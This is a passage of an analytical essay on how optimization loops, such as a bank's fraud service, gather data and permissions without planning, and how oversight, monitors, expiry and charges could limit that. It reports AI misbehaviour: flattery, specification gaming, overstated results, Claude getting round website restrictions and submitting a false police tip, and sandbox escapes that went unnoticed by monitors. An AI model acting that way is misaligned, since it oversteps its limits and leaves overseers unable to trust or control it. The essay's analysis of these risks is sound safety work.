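log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This comes to 2.05 nats for 20 variants and only 8.90 for 20,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the expression as an upper bound. The true shift can be much smaller if many variants are equally good. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes a case where the shift never exceeds 0.69 nats, regardless of the number of variants.

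Each weekly test is therefore unlikely to select a rare trait. If a share p of all variants have a trait, the best of N variants has it with a probability of at most N × p. For example, an elaborate scheme for getting round the privacy office might appear by chance in one variant in a million. Choosing the best of 20 could raise that to at most one in 50,000. Noise in the weekly figures would lower the probability, because the bank would sometimes pick the wrong variant.

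Simple advantages are much easier to find. If engineers add a certain data feed to one variant in ten on average, then in 88% of weeks at least one of the 20 variants will have it. If the feed produces the best results, the bank will usually adopt it within two weeks.

Selection can also build up over many weeks if each week's variants start from the previous week's winner. Over a year, the limits for 52 rounds add up to about 106 nats, which is enough to make an extremely unlikely sequence of changes typical. This works only if nearly every step improves results by itself. Suppose each of five new feeds has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a variant. If each feed helps on its own and the bank adds one at a time, it will have all five after about six weeks. If the feeds help only when all five are present, the chance that at least one of the year's 1,040 variants has them all is about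 1%.

The bound doesn't apply to gradient training, which adjusts a model's parameters thousands of times, using information about which direction reduces the error. Such training can move a model as far as its developers allow. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* compares selection from N variants with reinforcement learning limited to Δ nats, setting N to e^Δ. In this comparison, engineers would have to choose from about 22,000 variants to match a limit of 10 nats.

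OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o involved both kinds of optimization. The company chose it from a handful of finalists, and if there were five, that choice contributed at most 0.81 nats. But training on users' ratings had already influenced the finalists, so even weak selection among them could result in a model that flattered people heavily.

At the bank, though, only the outer loop can add a data feed, and a new feed is a simple, immediately useful change that even a short search can find. So a loop without a planner could still accumulate data, even though its search is probably too limited to find ways around human oversight.

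### Who sets the price of data?

Drexler makes nearly the opposite argument, that stronger optimization can make a system safer. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers because its designers removed everything that didn't make it faster. Drexler expects optimization to remove unneeded abilities from AI systems in the same way, if their objectives are limited in space, time and scope and penalize both resource use and unintended effects. A translation system under these conditions would lose any spare capacity for planning, since planning uses computing power without improving the translation. Drexler writes that optimized parts of an AI development system will likewise have no spare capacity for planning world domination.

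The argument works well for waste, but data that reduces fraud isn't waste. Suppose the bank loses $36 million divided by d each year when its fraud service uses d data feeds, and the fraud team pays a charge of c million dollars per feed. The team's total cost is

36/d + c × d,

which is lowest when d = 6/√c. Suppose also that each feed really costs the bank $4 million, made up of $1 million for the data and $3 million in expected privacy losses.

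| What the fraud team pays for | Charge per feed | Feeds it chooses | Full cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the purchase price | $0.25 million | 12 | $51 million |
| The purchase price | $1 million | 6 | $30 million |
| The purchase price and privacy losses | $4 million | 3 | $24 million |

Better optimization brings the service closer to three feeds if the charge is right, but closer to twelve if the charge is the lowest one. In the second case, a sloppy team might have stopped at eight, which would have cost the bank less.

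Drexler points out that developers need not use market prices and can set a higher charge for computing to keep a system's inputs, capacity and ability to plan small. This is an advantage over an economy, where nobody sets all the prices. The question then becomes who should set the charge. The fraud team knows most about what a feed is worth but has a reason to keep the charge low. The privacy office knows less about fraud and has a reason to keep it high. A finance office could set the charge with advice from both, but it would need to revise the figure as fraud changed.

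Some kinds of power also cost almost nothing to keep. Unlike a larger model, which costs more to run every day, permission to freeze accounts costs nothing on days when nobody uses it. Optimization that penalizes computing costs would therefore leave that permission in place. Similarly, CrowdStrike's ability to crash millions of computers cost the company little until the outage. A bank would have to penalize each permission separately, or make permissions expire, before optimization could remove them.

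The fraud service also fails one of Drexler's conditions, because its work has no end date. A charge for storing unused data would weaken, but not remove, the team's incentive to keep feeds in case of future attacks.

### Rivals and power over customers

A loop might optimize well and still have little power because customers can go elsewhere. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, developed a way to measure this. Let z(u) be the data on person u at present, and let z_f(u) be the data if the firm took action f. The firm's performative power over a group U is

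P = the largest value, over all available actions f, of the average over U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here dist is whatever distance the investigator cares about. For the bank, the actions could be stricter or looser blocking thresholds, and the distance could be the change in the number of card payments a customer makes each month. If the strictest available threshold would change that number by three on average, and no other action would change it more, P is 3.

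Investigators can set a lower limit on P by measuring the effect of any one action, without knowing what the firm wants or who its competitors are. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study of search advertising. Showing an advertisement in the first position instead of the second led to 0.0048 more clicks per display, a 21% rise from the second position's average of about 0.023. P is therefore at least 0.0048 for a firm that can swap the two positions, provided that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what others click. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the measure can be used in advance to see what a platform could do, or afterwards to quantify what it did.

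A firm's performative power, P, also limits how much it can gain by steering people. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, a model trained on existing data has a loss at most 4 × L × P above the lowest achievable loss.

Rivals can reduce this power sharply. In one model, people change their behaviour to satisfy a firm only to the extent that its service is worth more to them than the alternatives, so they have no reason to change if a rival is just as good. Hardt and colleagues prove that two firms are enough to bring performative power to zero in a simple market where people always choose the better offer, each firm accepts applicants above a threshold, and neither will operate at a loss.

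Customers who choose banks at random provide a gentler case. Suppose C banks run the rewards scheme from the earlier card example, in which 2.0 was the stable prediction and 2.4 was the best one for a bank that could steer its customers. Each bank predicts the spending of all customers but influences only its own share of them. When no bank can gain by changing its prediction alone, each predicts

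2 + 0.4/(2C − 1).

The figure is 2.4 for a single bank, 2.13 for two and 2.02 for ten, so the first competitor removes most of the steering. If all ten acted together, the figure would return to 2.4. Hardt and colleagues give shared ownership as one reason firms might act together.

A common supplier could have a similar effect. If ten banks buy the same fraud model from one vendor, a customer whom the model wrongly treats as a fraudster can't escape the error by changing banks. Counting banks would then greatly overstate how much competition restrains the loop.

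Competition weakens a bank's hold on its customers, but it also gives the bank a stronger reason to match its rivals' data and speed. A fraud service in a very competitive market might have little performative power and still add data feeds every year. The companies in Critch's production web are in roughly this position, since each has to keep up with the others and none controls the market.

The measure could still help detect dependence inside the bank, because the group U doesn't have to be customers. If U is the departments that use the fraud scores, and the action is withdrawing the scores for an hour in a test system, then P measures how much those departments' work would change. If P rose every year, that would be a warning that the service was becoming hard to remove, whatever happened to the bank's market share.

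### Does capable AI make the loop stronger?

The best-of-20 bound compares the winner with the variants that engineers would have produced anyway. If AI agents write better variants, the bound doesn't limit that improvement. The strength of a modern loop therefore depends partly on how good AI is at AI research.

Two tests from 2026 found serious weaknesses. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation that asked models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence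 that models can invent one.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers found flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with a different model and software had similar problems.

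The original authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were too poor for this to explain the rejections. The agents also did the opposite of hoarding resources. They spent less than half of their model budget, even though their instructions encouraged them to use the rest, and their work was worse as a result.

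An adaptation loop needs less originality than either test demanded. The bank already has a question, how to reduce fraud losses, and can measure whether a change helped. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents outperformed people at improving a fixed measure, including the speed of training a small language model. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* looks at a public contest of this kind and finds four recent improvements credited to AI systems. Its examples of deeper advances, such as a new optimization method that cut training time by 21%, come from people.

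Agents that are good at improving a number may also be good at cheating. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest in which three models tried to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. Claude Fable 5 was the best both at the task and at gaming its rules. If a bank put such an agent in its outer loop, "losses prevented" could improve faster, but it could also stop measuring anything useful sooner.

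Newer evidence from inside AI companies makes it harder to argue that distributed optimization is too weak to matter. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the independent research group METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People remained in control and used AI mainly as a research assistant. An Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment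 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A bank that judged its loop harmless because agents were bad at some step would need to reassess it every few months.

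The same report has some of the best evidence that a useful system can gain resources without seeking them. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. In a survey, researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing, or 40% of its staff in a separate question, to keep the best agents for three months. These are hypothetical answers from people who build the product, but they suggest strong dependence. People at OpenAI chose to use the agents more, and no agent needed to seek the computing, as in Drexler's account of tropisms.

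### When the loop contains a planner

A loop can become stronger without planning ahead. If an agent writes 200 variants overnight and the bank keeps the one with the lowest losses, much of the improvement still comes from selection, and the agent may not be considering next month's data access. The loop will probably accumulate useful data feeds faster than before, but for the same reasons.

The original question was whether a loop gathers power even when no model in it plans to. That question no longer applies if an agent decides what the loop should try to acquire and how to get it approved. The relevant arguments are then the older ones about what a capable agent wants and whether power would help it. Evidence about selection can't settle those arguments, because a planner could acquire five feeds that help only in combination.

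Current systems lie somewhere between the two. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one model carrying out the later stages of another's training from a fairly vague instruction. The instruction left many choices to the model, so the work presumably required planning. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August 2026, and that people still set priorities and decided what to deploy. Planning an experiment also differs from planning to get round an overseer, although the same abilities would help with both.

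A bank with agents in its outer loop could test which kind of loop it has by running two copies of the same agent with the same target and budget. One copy would see only how earlier versions performed against fraud. The other would also see the privacy office's rules and past refusals. If data access grew equally fast with both, selection for better results would be enough to explain the growth. If it grew faster with the copy that knew the rules, the bank would need to read that copy's proposals, because the agent might have stopped asking for feeds the office never allows or begun requesting forbidden data under another name.

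## Is the loop watched too closely for this to happen?

The second main reply to the worry about adaptation loops is that a grab for power would have to get past several people, and one of them would notice and refuse. A fraud-detection service, for example, can't buy its own data. Finance has to pay for a new data feed, the privacy office has to allow it, the red team attacks the version that uses it, and a manager decides whether to release that version.

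### Would the overseers collude or give up?

Overseers could fail because they work together against the bank, or because competition leaves them no time to do their jobs. Drexler argues that neither has to happen.

The argument about collusion concerns AI systems that answer questions and might agree to deceive people. Drexler expects these systems to collude more easily when they are few and similar, deal with each other repeatedly, can see each other's actions, and can succeed even if some refuse to join. Collusion is harder when there are many systems with different knowledge and opposed aims, and when a single defector can make it fail. The second arrangement is also better engineering, because competing proposers produce better answers and several critics catch more mistakes. The bank already works somewhat like this. The red team looks good when it exposes a weak model, and finance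 looks good when it saves money, so a plot to expand the fraud service would need people with opposed interests to keep quiet.

Drexler divides human involvement in AI research into participation, guidance and monitoring. People who participate work inside the process and can delay it. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results. Monitoring means watching things like information flows and resource allocation, and stepping in when necessary. Guidance and monitoring don't have to slow the work down. Drexler limits this argument to basic research and excludes applications that act directly on the world, such as a fraud service. But the bank could still use the distinction by reviewing each quarter what the service had acquired, even if competition forced it to drop the two-day approval step.

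Drexler also expects competition to push people out of quick tactical decisions but not strategic ones. For example, a bank has milliseconds to decide whether to block a payment, but months to decide how much customer data to hold in five years' time. An AI system that can make an excellent strategic decision could instead offer several excellent options, and senior people would have good reason to keep the choice for themselves.

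These arguments are fairly convincing against a plot, but power can accumulate without one. If staff settle the strategic question through a series of small purchases, it may never reach a senior person. Drexler accepts that effective oversight isn't enough to prevent enormous problems, because systems that give people what they think they want can still have bad results.

### Ten requests with good reasons

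Suppose the fraud team makes the following requests over three years.

| Request | Approved by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Device identifiers | Privacy office | One device often appears in many frauds |
| Phone locations | Privacy office | A stolen card is often far from its owner's phone |
| Five years of payment history instead of two | Privacy office | Rare but honest habits look less suspicious |
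| Records from two partner banks | Privacy office | Fraudsters move between banks |
| Login records | IT security | Fraudsters take over accounts before spending |
| A standby copy in a second data centre | IT security | An outage would let fraud through |
| Power to block cards without an analyst | Operations | Few analysts work at night |
| Power to freeze accounts for a day | Operations | Stolen money can leave within minutes |
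| Computing for hourly retraining | Finance | Fraud changes within hours |
| Automatic release of small updates | Release manager | Approval takes two days |

The service can now follow customers, cut off their money, replace its model every hour without a manager's approval, and keep running if a data centre fails. Nobody approved that combination. The privacy office saw the most requests, four of the ten.

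Each office could do its own job perfectly and still produce a bad total. Suppose each permission prevents $1 million of fraud a year and, by itself, brings $400,000 of expected harm, for example from a data leak. An office that compares the two figures sees a gain of $600,000 and approves. But permissions are more dangerous together, so suppose each pair adds another $150,000 of expected harm. With n permissions, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the net benefit in millions of dollars a year is

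0.6n − 0.15 × n(n − 1)/2.

The bank's annual gain peaks at $1.5 million with four permissions. The fifth adds nothing, and each one after that makes the bank worse off. With all ten, the bank loses $750,000 a year, although the gains projected in their approvals add up to $6 million.

A single refusal doesn't help much because these requests don't depend on each other, unlike a conspiracy in Drexler's account, which one defector can ruin. If the privacy office refuses the request for phone locations, the other nine requests still go ahead and the bank merely breaks even.

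Suppose the bank suspects bad intent, and investigators read the team's emails and the reasoning of any AI agents that drafted its requests. They find nothing, because every stated reason was true and nobody was hiding a larger plan. Most automated monitoring would also find nothing. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes effective monitoring as detecting mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. The fraud team made no mistake, had authority for everything it did and followed no strategy beyond reducing fraud, so even a perfect monitor of this kind would raise no alarm.

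Overseers can also see how much a loop has gained in total and welcome it, so close watching prevents accumulation only if they have a reason to object. Anthropic, for example, can see its own loop gaining resources and wants it to. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the value of the company's internal use of its Claude models, at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, that value overtook the company's monthly spending on staff, not counting share-based pay. Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next and that the computing it devotes to internal use compounds the gains.

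### How much do people still check?

Anthropic's development loop also gives some idea of how much people check once AI does most of the work. According to the company's own records, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. However, Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company's filing doesn't define a contribution or give the share of AI-written code that ships without human changes.

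Engineers increasingly direct and review this work instead of writing each line. Between July and September, the company added more than 45 times as much code per engineer each day as in 2024. If engineers still spent as many hours on code, each line would get about 2% of the human attention it got in 2024. This percentage is only a rough guide to the quality of checking, because software tests and AI reviewers also examine code, and a long routine change may need little thought.

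Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" is the second-highest level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At this level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

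To get these figures, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate or underrate its own part in a project, both steps could contain the same error. The rise since February is large enough that a moderate error wouldn't erase it, but the exact share is uncertain.

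People see very little of what Anthropic's AI agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system reads records of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

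That may be a sensible use of people's time if the automated systems choose the right 50. Requests like the fraud team's would probably not be among them, since each looks harmless and the ranking favours urgent cases. Anthropic says its monitoring should also catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which is closer to what a loop would require. To notice accumulation, though, the system would have to add up what agents had received with permission as well as look for what they did without it.

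In November 2026, Inc. Russia reports, AISI warned the British prime minister in a letter that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. AISI admitted that it didn't know when progress would speed up or by how much, and much of its evidence came from the developers' own estimates.

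### How well have the monitors worked?

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing a token or fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. The company called the real-world impact minimal.

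The case that drew most attention began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip from an invented witness. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. The police, who learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam and never reached the department's crime centre, so the city's spam filter had limited the damage long before Anthropic found the submission.

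In most of the October cases, Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. For example, Claude Mythos 5 found that a state agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token, and used one to query a database without paying the fee. Claude was trying to finish a task, not to build up access for later use, although looking for another way after being blocked resembles pursuit.

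The remedy most relevant to adaptation loops is that Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that encouraged Claude to get round restrictions. Retraining had apparently rewarded a habit the company didn't want, much as user ratings had rewarded flattery in ChatGPT. Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In a test, its new blocking measures stopped all the reported cases, although known cases are easier to block than new ones.

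AISI's research gives less reason for confidence about the future. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some of them faster than expected. Monitors often rely on the reasoning an agent writes down, but in tests described by 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among tested models was about six minutes.

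AISI also asked models to escape from a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the decline in its effectiveness would reverse by itself.

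Both sets of evidence are about what individual models did in particular tasks. They show that people can miss a clear breach for months and that some breaches are becoming harder to catch, but they don't measure whether a loop tends to gain access over many versions. If anything, a gradual gain in access should be harder to notice than a false police tip, because it need not break any rule.

### What do outside auditors examine?

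AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Auditors could compare each version's access with that of earlier versions, but published outside checks have mostly been about other things.

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an example. The section under review argues, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low. None of the section's eight main claims, as listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), concerns how much access Claude has gained from one version to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on the company's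 own report and that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions.

METR has much better access in its investigation of several earlier incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic, its agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. This access should help establish what the models did and why Anthropic missed it, but an investigation of incidents starts from something that went wrong, so the fraud team's ten approvals would never trigger one.

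Permanent outside evaluators could do more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track how much research AI does, how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing. A cumulative record would combine regular figures on computing with a list of the systems and data that each version of Claude can reach, but that list is not among the three published measures.

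Common standards for such checks are still at an early stage. Inc. Russia reports that AISI plans to publish draft voluntary industry standards within weeks of its November letter, covering the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. For now, developers decide how dangerous a product may be, and outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their own limits. The standards could include a comparison of access across versions, but no company would have to make one.

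### Recording the total

When nobody sees what a system's additions amount to together, the simplest remedy is to record them. For each version of the fraud service, the bank could list its data sources, permissions and computing costs, and the other systems that rely on it, with the date of each addition and who approved it. A committee with the authority to say no would compare the list with last year's. The list would have shown the privacy office that phone locations were going to a service that could already block cards.

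Old records have helped with another part of the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic searched its stored records and found models that had reached the open internet during tests, including one that had uploaded a malicious software package. But the incidents had already happened by then, and someone had to decide what to look for.

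A list of permissions is much smaller than 481 million transcripts, so it should be easy to keep. The larger problem is security, because a complete list of what the fraud service can reach would be very useful to an attacker. The list would also miss some dangers. CrowdStrike's power to crash millions of computers came from combining kernel access with fast updates, so the committee would need to ask what the permissions allow in combination.

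### Letting permissions expire

A record depends on someone acting on it, whereas a permission with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it.

Suppose the fraud service gains ten permissions a year. If permissions last forever, it will have 200 after 20 years. If each one expires after a year and reviewers renew a share r of them, the total levels off at

10 / (1 − r).

That is 50 permissions if reviewers renew 80% and 200 if they renew 95%. Reviewers have a strong reason to renew, because they will be blamed if they refuse a permission and fraud rises, but nobody will notice if they keep one the service no longer needs. To counter this, the bank could require the fraud team to run the model without a data source for a week, on a small share of payments, before asking to renew access to that source.

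Expiry could probably remove many permissions without anyone missing them. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that accounts in the cloud systems it examined used only 1% of the permissions they held. Microsoft sold software for managing permissions, so it had an interest in reporting a low figure, but many permissions would be unused even if the true figure were much higher. Expiry is less effective against permissions that the service uses every day, which would include all ten of the fraud team's.

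American states have tried something similar with public agencies. From 1976, about three dozen passed sunset laws, which close an agency unless the legislature renews it. Richard Kearney's survey *Sunset* (1990) found that around a third of those states had since repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took a great deal of legislators' time, and few major agencies closed. A bank's staff could tire of renewals too. At two hours each, 50 renewals a year would take 100 hours, and staff would be more tempted to approve them in bulk as the list grew.

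Expiry can also cause failures. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson software left millions of customers of the British mobile network O2 without data for most of a day. If the fraud service lost a crucial feed in the same way, fraudsters could benefit before anyone found the cause. The bank would need warnings well before each expiry date and a short, one-time emergency extension.

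### Charging for what the loop holds

Charging for permissions can limit how many a team takes, even when they help every day, but a flat charge would not have worked in the example of ten requests. Each permission was worth $1 million a year to the team, so the team would have bought all ten at a charge of $400,000 and none at any charge above $1 million.

A charge that rises with the number of permissions a team holds would work better. If the first permission costs $400,000 a year and each further one costs $150,000 more than the last, the fifth costs $1 million. The team would then stop at four or five of its own accord, and no committee would need to decide which ones. But the finance office would have to know the extra harm from each combination, which is much harder to estimate than the price of a data feed.

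Internal charges can change behaviour even when the money stays inside an organisation. Yale University tested this by charging some buildings $40 for each tonne of carbon dioxide that their energy use produced. *Lessons from first campus carbon-pricing scheme* (Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, 2017) reports that these buildings reduced their energy use compared with buildings that were not charged. The trial included only 20 buildings, and people who save energy rarely face an opponent who could take advantage. A fraud team that used less data could let through more fraud, so the bank would have to accept some visible losses in return for a lower risk of harm that may never occur.

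Computing is easier to price than data because it already has a market price, but permissions that use little computing would still need a separate charge.

### Separating those who run the loop from those who supply it

None of these measures will work if the fraud team keeps the record, renews its own permissions and sets its own charges. Banks learned this from the 1995 collapse of Barings, a British bank where Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million. Leeson ran both the trading and the office that recorded and settled the trades, so he could hide the losses for years. In 1994, the bank's internal auditors recommended splitting the two jobs, but managers did not do so.

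Separation doesn't always work. The French bank Société Générale kept trading apart from checking, but in 2008 it lost €4.9 billion through Jérôme Kerviel, a trader who had worked on the checking side and knew how to evade the checks. Both cases involved deliberate deception, so they are only indirect evidence about accumulation by honest teams. In the example of ten requests, different people already granted the resources, but the total still grew too large because none of them was responsible for it. Separation therefore has to be combined with the cumulative record, and one person or committee outside the fraud team must be able to refuse a request on the grounds that the service already has enough.

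This will make some mistakes more likely. Outsiders understand fraud less well than the team does, and a refusal could leave a weakness open for weeks. The bank could reduce this risk by letting the team use a new permission immediately in an emergency, as long as it expired after a month unless the outside committee approved it.

Automation could undo the separation even if the fraud team and the privacy office remain formally separate. If the fraud team uses an AI agent to write its requests and the privacy office uses a copy to assess them, both copies may find the same arguments persuasive and overlook the same risks. Drexler lists similarity and shared history among the conditions that make collusion easier, and two copies of one model have both. They could also make the same error without colluding. The bank could give the privacy office a model from another developer and the full list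 of existing permissions, and judge the office by the harm it prevents instead of how quickly it clears requests. That would cost more than running one agent everywhere, and the office would probably turn down some requests that deserved approval.
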